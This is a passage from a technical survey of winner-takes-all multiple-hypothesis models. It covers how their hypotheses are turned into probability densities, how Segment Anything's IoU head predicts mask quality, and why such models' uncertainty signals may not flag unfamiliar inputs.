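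The trained networks, which had 15 hypotheses, behaved as this suggests. The mean of the hypotheses was considerably off with squared distance, and their shares of the data were very uneven. Using the logarithmic distance kept the mean close to the truth throughout the day and made the shares nearly equal.

Leemann and colleagues also predicted a driver's next steering angle and acceleration, using about three million examples and 100 hypotheses. They fitted a single normal distribution to the hypotheses for each test input and computed the negative log-likelihood of the true action, which improved from −0.80 with squared distance to −1.44 with the logarithm. A smoother density with a kernel around each hypothesis gave a similar improvement, from −0.73 to −1.33.

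The gain of 0.64 is larger than the Gaussian formula predicts. If the actions were normally distributed, doubling the variance in both dimensions would make a difference of only about 0.19. Heavier tails could explain the larger gain, because drivers mostly make small corrections and occasionally brake or turn sharply. Squared distance assigns too many hypotheses to these sharp actions.

The guarantee for this correction applies only to continuous distributions and many hypotheses, so it does not help with the two-answer example, where the best hypotheses are still 0 and 10 whatever the probabilities. With few hypotheses, their spread still leaves out some of the variance within the cells. The correction should also raise the squared oracle error, because training no longer minimises it, but Leemann and colleagues do not report this error.

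### A variance for each hypothesis

The variance inside the cells can instead come from giving each hypothesis a spread of its own. Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple Hypothesis Dropout*, do this with random subnetworks, which arise when dropout switches off different units of one network. Training works as follows:

1. For each example, the procedure draws T random subnetworks and computes their predictions.
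2. Only the prediction closest to the answer gets a gradient.
3. The subnetworks share their weights, so the update also moves the predictions that lost.

At test time, the variance of the subnetworks' predictions estimates the variance of the answers. With T = 1, every subnetwork learns from all the answers and tends towards the mean answer, so the spread collapses. If T equals the number of subnetworks, the rule becomes ordinary WTA training.

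To find the best value of T, Nguyen and Liebowitz's team trained a very small network to match several target values for a single input. Over 30 trials, the predicted standard deviation was closest to the true one when T was between 50% and 70% of all subnetworks, and further off below 40% and above 80%. However, the targets came from a uniform distribution, for which even plain WTA has no density bias, so the test doesn't show that the method removes the threefold excess for a Gaussian. The simulations of Pierzchlewicz and colleagues suggest that the right T depends on the shape and dimension of the distribution, since training on the closest of T random predictions also minimises a best-of-N error.

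For inputs with several separate answers, the full model combines several such networks. Each provides a mean and a variance, and another output gives the networks' weights. By the law of total variance, this model can represent both the distance between the answers and the scatter around each. On a standard toy problem, where some inputs have three possible answers, three networks fitted all three branches and their widths. A mixture with ordinary dropout fitted neither the means nor the widths well. The evidence is a plot of the samples, with no measure of calibration.

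The larger experiments used the method in image generators that build images from a small codebook of learned vectors. On a data set of faces, adding a variance to the vectors let a codebook of 16 entries match the image quality of an ordinary codebook of 256. This shows that the learned variances carry useful information about the images, but not that they measure uncertainty accurately. Nguyen and Liebowitz's team expect some connection with uncertainty estimation and leave it to future work.

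## Turning hypotheses into a probability density

Suppose a model's hypotheses for a waiting time are 4 and 9 minutes, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. If these are treated as weighted points, 6 minutes has zero probability, and so does 4.01. The negative log-likelihood is then infinite for practically every real answer, so it cannot be used to compare a WTA model with models that predict a density. In 2024, Letzelter and colleagues avoided this problem by spreading the probability of each hypothesis over the answers near it. They do this after training, so all the versions below use the same hypotheses fₖ(x) and scores γₖ(x).

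### Points, cells and kernels

**Point masses** are the weighted points that rMCL already provides. If the scores are correct, each cell has its true probability, but the model does not describe how answers vary inside a cell.

**Uniform cells** spread each score evenly over its cell:

p̂(y | x) = γₖ(x) ÷ volume of cell k, for y in cell k

This is a histogram whose bins move with the input. One weakness is that the outermost cells extend to infinity unless the user limits the possible answers, and in many dimensions that limit largely determines the result. In *Voronoi Density Estimator for High-Dimensional Data*, Polianskii, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) estimated a ten-dimensional Gaussian this way from 1,000 points, using a box as the limit. More than 85% of the samples from their estimate fell in cells that touched the edge of the box. Uniform cells also fit poorly when the answers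 cluster tightly. In one of Letzelter and colleagues' synthetic tests, a single hypothesis was correctly placed at the centre of a narrow bell curve, but its cell was much wider than the curve.

**Kernel-WTA** places a kernel K_h, such as a bell curve of width h, on every hypothesis:

p̂(y | x) = Σₖ γₖ(x) K_h(fₖ(x), y)

A mixture density network has the same form, but learns a separate width for each bell curve and trains on the likelihood directly.

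**Voronoi-WTA** cuts each kernel off at the border of its cell and rescales what remains:

p̂(y | x) = γₖ(x) K_h(fₖ(x), y) ÷ Vₖ, for y in cell k

where Vₖ = ∫ over cell k of K_h(fₖ(x), u) du

Vₖ is the share of the kernel that lies inside its own cell. Dividing by Vₖ gives the cell a total probability of γₖ(x). Polianskii and colleagues had cut off kernels in this way to estimate one fixed distribution from a set of data points, and Letzelter and colleagues took the idea from them.

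### How a wide kernel leaks

Take hypotheses at 0 and 10 with correct scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The border between the cells is at 5. Under Kernel-WTA with a Gaussian kernel, the probability of an answer above 5 is

0.1 × Φ(5/h) + 0.9 × Φ(−5/h)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The second term is the probability that leaks across from the common hypothesis. The rare cell should have a probability of 0.10, but it gets 0.12 at h = 2.5, 0.23 at h = 5 and 0.35 at h = 10. As h grows further, the value approaches 0.5, so a very wide kernel undoes the work of the scores and returns to equal weighting. Voronoi-WTA gives 0.10 at every width.

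Cutting off the kernels also has drawbacks. The predicted density drops abruptly by a factor of nine at the cell boundary at 5, even if the true density is smooth. The cut also moves the mean. At h = 5, the mean of the truncated left kernel is −1.4 instead of 0, and the mean of the whole prediction is −0.15 instead of 1. Kernel-WTA keeps the mean at 1 because its kernels stay symmetrical. Letzelter and colleagues describe the shift as slight, which is fair when h is small compared with the cell. At h = 2.5, for example, the mean is 0.89.

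In *An Efficient and Continuous Voronoi Density Estimator*, Marchetti, Polianskii and colleagues (2023) propose a continuous alternative to earlier Voronoi estimators, which they call "highly discontinuous and computationally expensive". The computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of points. It estimates a single distribution from a data set, so a WTA model would need a version that adapts to each input.

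### Choosing the width and measuring the cells

After training, Letzelter and colleagues choose the h that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on validation data. The validation curve is U-shaped because answers between the hypotheses get almost no density when h is too small, and the density blurs when h is too large. A simple search that keeps narrowing an interval finds the curve's lowest point. In their regression tests, they set aside 20% of the training data for this search and tried values of h between 0.1 and 2.

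The chosen h applies to every hypothesis and input. For Kernel-WTA with a Gaussian kernel, it adds h² to the predicted variance in each dimension. This makes up for the variance within each cell, which the hypotheses leave out, but by the same amount for every input.

Voronoi-WTA also needs the shares Vₖ. On a line, each cell is an interval and the formula for the normal distribution gives Vₖ directly. In more dimensions the cells have complicated shapes, and the procedure estimates Vₖ with random rays:

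1. Draw random directions s of unit length from hypothesis fₖ.
2. For each direction, find the distance r to the border of the cell. This is the smallest positive value of ‖fⱼ − fₖ‖² ÷ (2 s·(fⱼ − fₖ)) over the other hypotheses j.
3. Compute the share of the kernel's weight in that direction that lies within distance r. For a Gaussian kernel in two dimensions, it is 1 − exp(−r²/2h²).
4. Average these shares over all the rays.

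Each ray takes a number of operations proportional to K times the dimension. Letzelter and colleagues used 40 rays per cell for their two-dimensional tests. Polianskii and colleagues chose 5,000 after checking when their estimates stabilized on a ten-dimensional Gaussian and on images of handwritten digits. In a WTA model, the hypotheses move with the input, so the volumes must be recomputed for each new input. But computing the likelihood of one answer requires only the volume of the cell that contains it.

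Sampling doesn't require computing any volumes. The procedure picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its score, then draws from that hypothesis's kernel until a sample falls in its cell.

### What the theory guarantees

As K grows, the probability that Voronoi-WTA assigns to any ordinary region approaches the true probability, whatever h is. Letzelter and colleagues prove this under three main assumptions: the possible answers are bounded, the true density stays above a positive minimum, and training has reached the global minimum of both the WTA loss and the score loss.

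The proof assumes that the density is positive everywhere. As the number of hypotheses grows, the best arrangement then spreads them everywhere, so all the cells shrink. For any region of answers, a cell wholly inside it contributes the right probability, because its score is correct and all its probability stays within the region. Only cells that straddle the region's border can cause an error, and their total probability goes to zero as they shrink.

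The argument does not depend on the kernel's shape, so it applies to both uniform cells and point masses, even though point masses have an infinite negative log-likelihood. The theorem is about the probabilities of regions and does not guarantee a good likelihood. It also does not cover Kernel-WTA, which converges to a blurred version of the true distribution when h is fixed. For example, a Gaussian with variance σ² is estimated as having variance σ² + h², so h must shrink as K grows to remove the blur.

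Letzelter and colleagues also compare the hypotheses with a fixed grid of K points, the centres of an ordinary histogram's bins. Their measure is the quantisation error, another name for the expected WTA loss under squared distance. For large K it is approximately

WTA: J_d × (∫ p(y | x)^(d/(d+2)) dy)^((d+2)/d) × K^(−2/d)

grid: (d/12) × (volume of the answer space)^(2/d) × K^(−2/d)

where d is the dimension of the answer and J_d is a constant that depends only on d, with J₁ = 1/12. Both errors fall at the same rate, but the grid's error depends only on the size of the answer space, while the WTA error is smaller when the answers are concentrated. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in an interval from −1 to 1, the grid's error is about 12 times as large, and it would need 3.5 times as many points to catch up. For a uniform density on a line the two errors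 are equal, because the best hypotheses then form a regular grid themselves.

The grid formula also assumes that the density has no abrupt jumps, and the proof that the grid's constant is larger covers one, two and very many dimensions. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that training reaches the global minimum. Perera and colleagues warn that a local minimum can be arbitrarily poor. However, the errors of Letzelter and colleagues' trained networks match Zador's formula, which supports the assumption.

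Later work has used this theory more than the densities. TimeMCL, the forecaster by Cortés and colleagues, builds on the theory but uses no kernels. The forecaster *TimePre* (2025) cites the 2024 work for the view that MCL approximates a distribution with a fixed number of points. The thesis abstract in Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Victor Letzler* (2026) presents the truncated-kernel density as a main result, but says the probabilistic interpretation of MCL "is not fully understood yet".

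### Tests on synthetic data

Letzelter and colleagues trained small networks on four two-dimensional problems with known densities: a single bell curve, two interlocking crescents that rotate as the input changes, a checkerboard that gradually turns into its opposite, and a mixture of uniform squares and bell curves. Each problem had 100,000 training examples.

The mixture density network had the best likelihood on the single bell curve, as expected of a model built from bell curves. On the other shapes, Voronoi-WTA matched it when h was well tuned. The histogram generally needed many more points to compete, but it did well on the checkerboard with exactly 16 bins, which lined up with the 16 squares.

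Kernel-WTA and Voronoi-WTA gave the same results at small h, where hardly any of a kernel crosses its cell's border. As h increased, the likelihood of Voronoi-WTA levelled off near that of uniform cells, while Kernel-WTA's kept getting worse. With few, widely separated hypotheses, cutting the kernels off at the borders made little difference over a broad range of h. The main benefit of Voronoi-WTA in these tests is therefore that a badly chosen h worsens the likelihood less.

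### Regression benchmarks

Letzelter and colleagues tested regression on ten standard data sets with one observed answer per input. They compared WTA models, each with five hypotheses, against mixture density networks and published results for deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks that each predict a mean and a variance. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Values can be negative because a density can exceed 1, and they are comparable only within a row.

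| Data set | Examples | Deep ensembles | Mixture density network | Kernel-WTA | Voronoi-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 1.18 | 2.43 | 2.23 | 2.05 |
| Boston | 506 | 2.41 | 2.95 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Energy | 768 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 2.27 | 2.22 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.06 | 3.96 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.94 | −1.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −1.20 | −0.87 | −0.73 | −0.85 |
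| Power | 9,568 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 2.85 |
| Naval | 11,934 | −5.63 | −5.47 | −1.94 | −3.52 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.83 | – | 2.39 | 2.42 |
| Year | 515,345 | 3.35 | – | 3.26 | 3.29 |

(The mixture density network did not converge on the two largest data sets.)

Voronoi-WTA beat deep ensembles on three of the ten data sets, including the two largest. On Protein, the difference of 0.41 means it gave the true answer about 1.5 times as much density as the ensembles did, as a geometric average. On Naval, it gave the true answer only about an eighth as much. Voronoi-WTA beat the mixture density network in four of the eight available comparisons.

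On the Year dataset, the mean prediction of Voronoi-WTA had a slightly higher root-mean-square error than that of deep ensembles (9.09 against 8.89). Voronoi-WTA's better likelihood on this dataset must therefore come from the shape of its density.

Letzelter and colleagues attribute the poor results on small data sets to competition between the heads, each of which learns from only a fraction of the examples. This fits Yacht and Energy, but Naval has almost 12,000 examples. The kernel may have been too wide there. The search allowed no h below 0.1, and the Kernel-WTA result did not vary, to two decimals, across the 20 train–test splits. A kernel much wider than the prediction errors would produce this, because h alone would then determine the likelihood. Cutting the kernels off at the cell borders improved the Naval result by 1.58, far more than on any other data set.

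On the other datasets the two WTA estimators performed similarly, and Kernel-WTA was slightly ahead on Power, Protein and Year. With only five hypotheses and a carefully tuned h, there is little leakage to prevent.

### Sounds with a known spread

The audio test again used sound localisation, but Letzelter and colleagues added noise to the training labels by randomly shifting the recorded direction of each sound. The standard deviation of the shift depended on the type of sound and ranged from 5 to 55 degrees, so a good model should predict a narrow density for some sounds and a wide one for others. The kernels were von Mises–Fisher distributions, the equivalent of bell curves on a sphere. Their width h is roughly an angle in radians, so 0.3 is about 17 degrees and 1.0 is about 57.

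| Estimator | K | h = 0.3 | h = 0.5 | h = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi-WTA | 9 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.57 |
| Voronoi-WTA | 25 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Kernel-WTA | 9 | 1.26 | 1.50 | 2.08 |
| Kernel-WTA | 25 | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.09 |

A model that assigned equal probability density to all directions would have a negative log-likelihood of log 4π, or 2.53. With 25 hypotheses, widening the kernel from 0.3 to 1.0 raised Kernel-WTA's negative log-likelihood most of the way to that value, from 1.23 to 2.09, but raised Voronoi-WTA's only from 1.15 to 1.22. Adding hypotheses improved Voronoi-WTA at every width but hardly helped Kernel-WTA, whose wide kernels blur the finer detail.

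A mixture density network with von Mises–Fisher components had a slightly better likelihood than either. It had the advantages of learning a separate width for each component and of being tested on artificial noise with nearly the same shape as those components. However, its quantisation error was higher, at 0.0029 against 0.0017 for the WTA model with 25 hypotheses.

### Likelihood and the individual prediction

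A low negative log-likelihood on test data is stronger evidence than a low oracle error, because it depends on the scores and the width as well as the positions. Its expected value is lowest for the true density, so it does not reward false certainty as the average earth mover's distance can. But it is an average over inputs, so it can hide errors that cancel out.

The shared width can cause such errors. Suppose a model has one hypothesis, always at the true mean, and the answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. The best shared width h is √5, about 2.2, so the model predicts the same spread for every input. Its average negative log-likelihood is only 0.26 higher than with the correct widths, but the density does not distinguish the more uncertain inputs from the rest. The problem shrinks with more hypotheses, because they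 move further apart when the answers are more scattered. In Voronoi-WTA, the smaller cells also truncate the kernels more.

Because h comes from validation data, it also suits the model's errors on similar data. Letzelter and colleagues leave the effect of a shift between validation and test data to future work.

A user cannot check the likelihood of a new prediction, because computing it requires the true answer. The user can, however, compute the width or entropy of the predicted density, and either can serve as a confidence signal. The density describes how likely different answers are for the given input, and it integrates to 1 even if the training data contained nothing like that input.

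## Predicting the error of each hypothesis

Win probabilities add up to one however bad the hypotheses are, so they don't measure error. Suppose a model predicts three possible positions for a pedestrian, 10 metres apart along an east-west street. In one scene, the pedestrian ends up at the first, second or third position with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In another, the pedestrian takes a path that the model never learned about, and each possible endpoint is 100 metres further north, with the same probabilities as before. The nearest hypothesis to each endpoint doesn't change, so scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are correct in both scenes. But the expected distances from the three hypotheses to the pedestrian are 7, 7 and 13 metres in the first scene, and about 100 metres for all three in the second.

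An output that estimates each hypothesis's error could therefore separate the two scenes, which perfect scores cannot do. It would also rank the hypotheses differently than the scores do. In the first scene, the middle hypothesis wins less often than the first hypothesis but has the same expected distance, because it is never more than 10 metres off.

There are two versions of this error, and they behave differently:

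eₖ = E[ ℓ(fₖ(x), Y) | x ]

rₖ = E[ ℓ(fₖ(x), Y) | x, Y in cell k ]

The first is the expected error over all possible answers, while the second includes only the answers for which hypothesis k wins. For all three hypotheses, rₖ is zero in the first scene and 100 metres in the second. The sum of the rₖ, each weighted by the probability of its cell, is the expected oracle error for that input. Under squared distance, this is also the variance inside the cells, which the spread of the hypotheses does not include.

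### The overlap head of Segment Anything

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues at Meta, 2023) introduced the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a widely used WTA model that predicts the quality of each hypothesis instead of its probability of winning. The user marks an object in an image, for example with a click, and SAM predicts its mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns three masks, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a subpart.

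The measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't touch. Training on a single click works as follows:

1. The network outputs three masks and a predicted IoU for each.
2. The WTA rule corrects only the mask with the lowest loss.
3. A small extra head learns to predict the real IoU by minimising the squared difference.

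At test time, SAM ranks its masks by predicted IoU and uses the top one by default. Mintun and colleagues also used the IoU head to build their training data. An earlier version of SAM segmented 11 million photographs from a grid of points, and they kept the 1.1 billion masks that had a predicted IoU of at least 0.88 and changed little when the pixel threshold moved. They trained the standard model only on these masks, so its IoU head learned mainly from objects for which an earlier head had already predicted a high IoU.

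*SAM 2* (2024), which extends the model to video, replaces the squared difference with the absolute difference. It also trains the predicted IoU of all three masks, "to encourage better learning of when a mask might be bad", while still correcting only the best mask itself. Such details change what the head estimates. Suppose a click means the shirt with probability 0.6 and the person with probability 0.4, the shirt covers half of the person, and the model outlines both perfectly. The ideal predictions are then:

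| Training of the overlap head | Shirt mask | Person mask |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All masks, squared difference | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All masks, absolute difference | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Training on the winner alone gives the counterpart of rₖ, and both masks get a predicted IoU of 1 because each outlines an object perfectly. Training on all masks with the squared difference gives the counterpart of eₖ. SAM 2's rule uses the absolute difference, which is minimized by the median instead of the mean, so the shirt mask gets a predicted IoU of 1 even though it is the wrong object 40% of the time. Mintun and colleagues describe the output as the overlap between a mask and "the object it covers", which corresponds to the first row and differs from the overlap with the object the user wanted.

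### Predicted and real overlap in ordinary photographs

Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2025) tested SAM 2's IoU predictions in *UncertainSAM*. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the largest model's predicted IoU had a correlation of 0.49 with the real IoU, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation. They then trained a small network on SAM 2's internal features, without changing SAM 2. This network's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the real IoU, so they accounted for about half of the variation.

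They also tested the ranking by replacing the masks with the true ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measuring how quickly the average IoU rose. On the scale below, 100% is the best possible order and 0% the worst, so a random order gets 50%. Entropy here is the average uncertainty of the mask's pixel probabilities.

| Data set | SAM 2's predicted IoU | Pixel entropy | Added network |
|---|---|---|---|
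| DAVIS | 83.4% | 82.0% | 91.6% |
| ADE20k | 75.4% | 70.2% | 92.6% |
| MOSE | 89.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| COCO | 79.6% | 74.3% | 90.0% |
| SA-V | 80.8% | 79.6% | 89.4% |

SAM 2's own predictions are useful on these images, but the added network outperforms them on every data set. Part of its advantage probably comes from training on similar images. Kaiser and colleagues trained it separately on the training images of each data set, except for MOSE, where they used the network trained on SA-V. Its lead is smallest on MOSE, at 3.3 points.

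These figures don't measure how well a mask is chosen from the three, because the test always used the mask closest to the truth. In a separate test, Kaiser and colleagues let SAM 2 choose the mask with the highest predicted IoU and tried to identify the choices that most needed correcting. The predicted IoU did much worse here, at 64.1% on COCO and 58.9% on SA-V. A network trained to predict the loss in IoU from a wrong choice reached 94.9% and 94.6%.

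SAM 2's features evidently contain the necessary information. In a test with the smallest SAM 2 model on COCO, an added network still reached 86.9% using only the features that feed SAM 2's own overlap head. The head's weakness at this task therefore seems to come from its training. It predicts the quality of outlines, so it will not flag a mask that is an excellent outline of the wrong object.

The original SAM had a similar problem. Mintun and colleagues tested it on 23 data sets with one click per object. SAM's top-ranked mask beat RITM, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, on 16 of them. The best of its three masks, chosen by comparison with the ground truth, beat RITM on all 23. No scoring head could close this gap completely, because a single click often doesn't make clear which object the user means.

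Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *SAMRefiner*, a method that uses SAM to clean up rough masks. Choosing by predicted IoU gave better masks than SAM's single-mask mode, but worse ones than choosing by real IoU. They attribute this gap to the IoU-prediction head never having been trained on the intended kind of object. With simple click prompts, each candidate's overlap with the rough mask was a better guide to the best candidate than SAM's predicted IoU. They therefore use the rough masks to retune the head's last layer with a ranking loss, which requires no new annotation.

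### Scans, shadows and metal parts

A high predicted IoU can be more misleading when the task differs from ordinary photography. *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023) uses SAM to find pores in 3D-printed metal. SAM's part-level masks fitted the pores best, but its whole-object masks usually had a predicted IoU above 0.88 to 0.90, so the filter used to build SAM's training data would have accepted most of them.

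Some work on medical images adds another uncertainty estimate or retrains part of SAM. *SAM-U* (2023) draws several slightly different boxes around the same structure in photographs of the retina and estimates uncertainty from the resulting masks. On degraded images, using several boxes gave a lower calibration error than using one. *Confidence-Calibrating Regularization for Robust Brain MRI Segmentation Under Domain Shift* (2025) retrains SAM's mask decoder with a penalty for confident mistakes.

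Brouwers, Xing and Timans (2025) compared four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to SAM 2 in *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation*. Their eight data sets include shadows, glass, camouflaged animals and CT scans of the spleen. Three of the methods measure how much the mask varies when the image, the box prompt or the last layer's weights change slightly. The fourth is a small network that learns to predict a variance for each pixel. They fitted or trained all four methods only on SAM's usual kind of photograph.

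The correlation between uncertainty and error across pixels was generally above 0.5. It was highest when the last layer's weights varied and lowest for the learned variance. For the three sampling methods, some of this correlation follows from the definitions. Uncertainty is the entropy of the pixel's probability and error is the gap between that probability and the truth, so a pixel with a probability near 0.5 automatically scores high on both. Confident mistakes, which matter most for a warning, lower the correlation.

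Brouwers and colleagues also gained little from feeding the uncertainty maps back into SAM 2 to improve its masks. On one set of shadow images, the average IoU rose from 65.7% to 67.7%, but it rose to 67.9% when they used a constant map instead. They did not test SAM 2's own overlap head.

Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) test learned uncertainty under shift more sharply in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*. They argue that a single score per mask cannot show which pixels are unreliable, so they gave SAM 2 a decoder that also estimates uncertainty at every pixel. They trained it on MOSE, a set of videos with many overlapping objects, and tested it on 23 other data sets, from aerial images to X-rays of luggage. They measured the share of image patches that were either accurate with low uncertainty or inaccurate with high uncertainty, which would be about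 50% if the uncertainty were random.

The decoder scored 86.9% on MOSE and averaged 55.4% elsewhere, with scores ranging from 9.0% to 99.7%. A low score can come from false alarms on accurate patches as well as from confident mistakes. Still, the estimates had become a poor guide for correcting masks. When the researchers deleted the most uncertain fragments of each mask, the masks got slightly worse on average.

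The proposed remedy is to train the decoder on images that two other networks have distorted in colour and shape to make it fail. This raised the average on the other data sets to 63.7%, and deleting uncertain fragments now helped slightly, but the score on MOSE fell to 81.6%. The added decoder estimates pixel uncertainty instead of IoU, so these results do not directly test SAM's head. They show that an error signal can work well on familiar images and lose most of its value on new ones.

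### A separate score for absence

All three masks may be wrong because the object isn't there. Later versions of SAM have a separate output for this case. *MoSAM* (2025) explains that, for each video frame, SAM 2 predicts the IoU of each mask and whether the object is visible. *SAM 3* (2025) takes short phrases such as "yellow school bus" as prompts and finds every matching object. Its presence head estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image, so the rest of the network only has to locate it. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes this output as one number for the whole image, alongside the probabilities for each pixel.

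A presence score can be low whatever the masks look like, whereas win probabilities always sum to one. But the presence score is also learned and can be wrong. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) tested SAM 3 with phrases such as "transparent object" and found that a low presence score could block every detection even though another part of the network responded to the concept. The paper's remedy is a separate presence decoder, trained on images in which someone has verified that the concept is absent.

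The presence score has not replaced the ranking of masks. When SAM 1, 2 or 3 returns several masks, *BALD-SAM* (2026) still picks the one with the highest predicted quality. It adds a head to produce calibrated probabilities, on the grounds that SAM's binary masks do not provide them.

### How far predicted error can serve as a warning

Predicted error has the advantage of an absolute scale. It can be low or high for every hypothesis at once, so in principle it can reveal inputs on which they all fail. Two difficulties limit this use.

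One problem is that a low predicted IoU can reflect ambiguity rather than a bad mask. When the head was trained on all masks with the squared difference, the perfect shirt and person masks had predicted IoUs of only 0.8 and 0.7, even though the image was familiar. A threshold of 0.85 would reject both. Training the head only on winning masks avoids this, but then it learns nothing from the bad masks that lose.

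The other difficulty is that the head learns from familiar examples. Suppose nearly all winning masks in the training data have a real IoU between 0.80 and 0.95. A head that always outputs 0.87 is then rarely off by more than 0.08, so training does little to teach it to recognise a bad outline, and it would output 0.87 for a strange scan too. Training on the losing masks, as SAM 2 does, supplies many examples with low IoU, but most of those masks are bad because they outline another object, not because the image is strange.

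SAM's overlap head also uses features from the decoder that produces the masks. If a tumour produces features like those of an ordinary round object, the mask and its predicted IoU can both be wrong. A separate error predictor, which is an option in traffic forecasting, would avoid the shared decoder but would still depend on familiar examples.

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) offers a guarantee instead of a learned estimate. It uses labelled examples to decide which masks to return so that, with a chosen probability, at least one exceeds a chosen IoU. Like an oracle error, the guarantee applies to the best mask in the set but doesn't identify which mask that is. It also assumes that the labelled examples and the new images come from the same distribution. A hospital that changed its scanner would need to label new examples before relying on the guarantee again.

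## Why an unfamiliar input need not look uncertain

In 2024, Letzelter and colleagues wrote that there was "no current evidence" that their density estimator could assess its own confidence, and there still seems to be none. No published study appears to have measured how well a WTA model's scores, spread or likelihood separate OOD inputs from normal ones. The closest thing to a direct test comes from traffic forecasting.

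### Scores on unfamiliar traffic scenes

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) divided about 45,000 Waymo scenes so that the test scenes differed from the training scenes in one chosen respect. In one division, they held out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, which annotators had judged irrelevant to the self-driving car, and deleted those road users before testing. Two of the forecasters tested, Wayformer and MTR, normally train with a WTA loss. The final error of the nearest of six predicted paths rose by 21% for both, from 2.43 to 2.94 metres for Wayformer and from 3.24 to 3.93 metres for MTR.

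The Brier-adjusted error includes a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the nearest path. This penalty rose from 0.475 to 0.542 for Wayformer and from 0.516 to 0.625 for MTR, but hardly changed when the scenes were divided at random.

Such a rise could occur because the scores flatten on unfamiliar scenes, which a user could treat as a warning, or because they stay just as confident and are wrong more often. For example, a model might always give its favourite path 0.6 and each of the other five 0.08. Its penalty would rise from 0.475 to 0.542 if the favourite won 44% of the time instead of 54%, with no change in the scores. The published averages cannot distinguish the two causes. They only rule out complete flattening, because six equal probabilities would give a penalty of 0.694.

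### What the losses leave open

There is a general reason to doubt that the signals must respond. Let p(x) be the density of input x in the training distribution, and R(x) the expected loss at that input, including the score loss if the model has score heads. Training minimises

∫ p(x) R(x) dx

The argument then has four steps:

1. The loss counts only inputs like those in training. Where p(x) is zero, R(x) can take any value at no cost.
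2. The guarantees hold input by input. They put each hypothesis at the mean of its cell and each score at the cell's probability, on the assumption that the network can fit every input separately. With that much freedom, correct outputs for one input imply nothing about the outputs for another.
3. Nothing in the loss refers to distance from the training data. It has no term that pushes hypotheses apart, flattens scores or raises a predicted error as inputs become stranger.
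4. Spread, scores, predicted density and predicted error all depend on these outputs alone. Training therefore does not guarantee that any of them will signal an unfamiliar input.

Suppose we change only how a perfectly trained WTA model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so that for each one it picks a familiar input at random and returns that input's outputs. The training loss does not change, but every signal now has the same distribution on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Each signal's AUROC is therefore 50%. If the model instead always picks the familiar input with the most confident outputs, the AUROC falls towards zero.

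The argument applies to any network that learns only from labelled examples. But no real network works like this lookup, so the argument doesn't show that the signals fail in practice. WTA models have a further difficulty, which two simpler cases illustrate.

### Two answers everywhere, or only one

Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 in training and every input has two equally likely answers, 2 − x and x − 2. Two hypotheses learn these answers exactly, and both scores are 0.5. The normalised scores are as even as possible on every familiar input, so on an unfamiliar input they can only stay even or become less even. A detector that treats even scores as a sign of unfamiliarity therefore has an AUROC of at most 50%.

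The variance of the hypotheses, V, is (2 − x)², which falls from 4 to 1 over the training range. If both heads continue in straight lines, V reaches 0 at x = 2, where the model looks completely certain. V then rises again, but does not exceed 4, its maximum over the training range, until x passes 4. If the answers had moved apart as x increased, V would have risen from the start. V outside the training range therefore depends on a trend in the answers, which need not be related to how unfamiliar the input is.

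Now suppose that every input has one answer, y = x, and that the first of two hypotheses wins every time. The second never gets a gradient, and might output 7 whatever the input. (In a network with shared layers, its output would drift during training, but no example would pull it towards the answer.) The score labels are always 1 for the first hypothesis and 0 for the second, so the score heads can fit them perfectly while ignoring the input. They would then also give 1 and 0 for an unfamiliar input, and the total of the raw scores would look normal too.

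The spread is misleading here. V is (7 − x)²/4, which lies between 9 and 12.25 on familiar inputs, where the model is always right. At x = 7, far outside the training range, V is 0. Weighting the hypotheses by their scores removes the idle one, but the weighted variance is then 0 for every input, familiar or not.

The two heads could also divide the inputs between them, as the CIFAR-10 networks divided the classes. Training would then correct only one head on each familiar input, so the heads would normally disagree even on familiar data. They need not disagree more strongly on unfamiliar inputs, where neither head has learned anything.

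When each familiar input has only one answer, the relaxed WTA loss pulls the losing heads slightly toward the right answer, since the mean of a single answer is that answer. Given enough training, all the heads agree on familiar inputs, so V is zero there and can't be lower on any other input. Disagreement in an ensemble is supposed to work this way, but the pattern fails once some familiar inputs have several answers.

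### Disagreement in deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble start from different random weights and train separately. Letzelter and colleagues described such ensembles in 2023 as a widespread way to estimate ignorance. Each member learns to fit all the data, or most of it if they train on different subsets, so the members tend to agree where data are plentiful. Away from the data, nothing forces them to agree, and their different starting weights can lead to different predictions. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for classifiers, uses the diversity of the members to describe ignorance and the individual members to estimate ambiguity.

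WTA heads disagree on familiar inputs by design, so the same formula means something different for them. If member m of an ensemble predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

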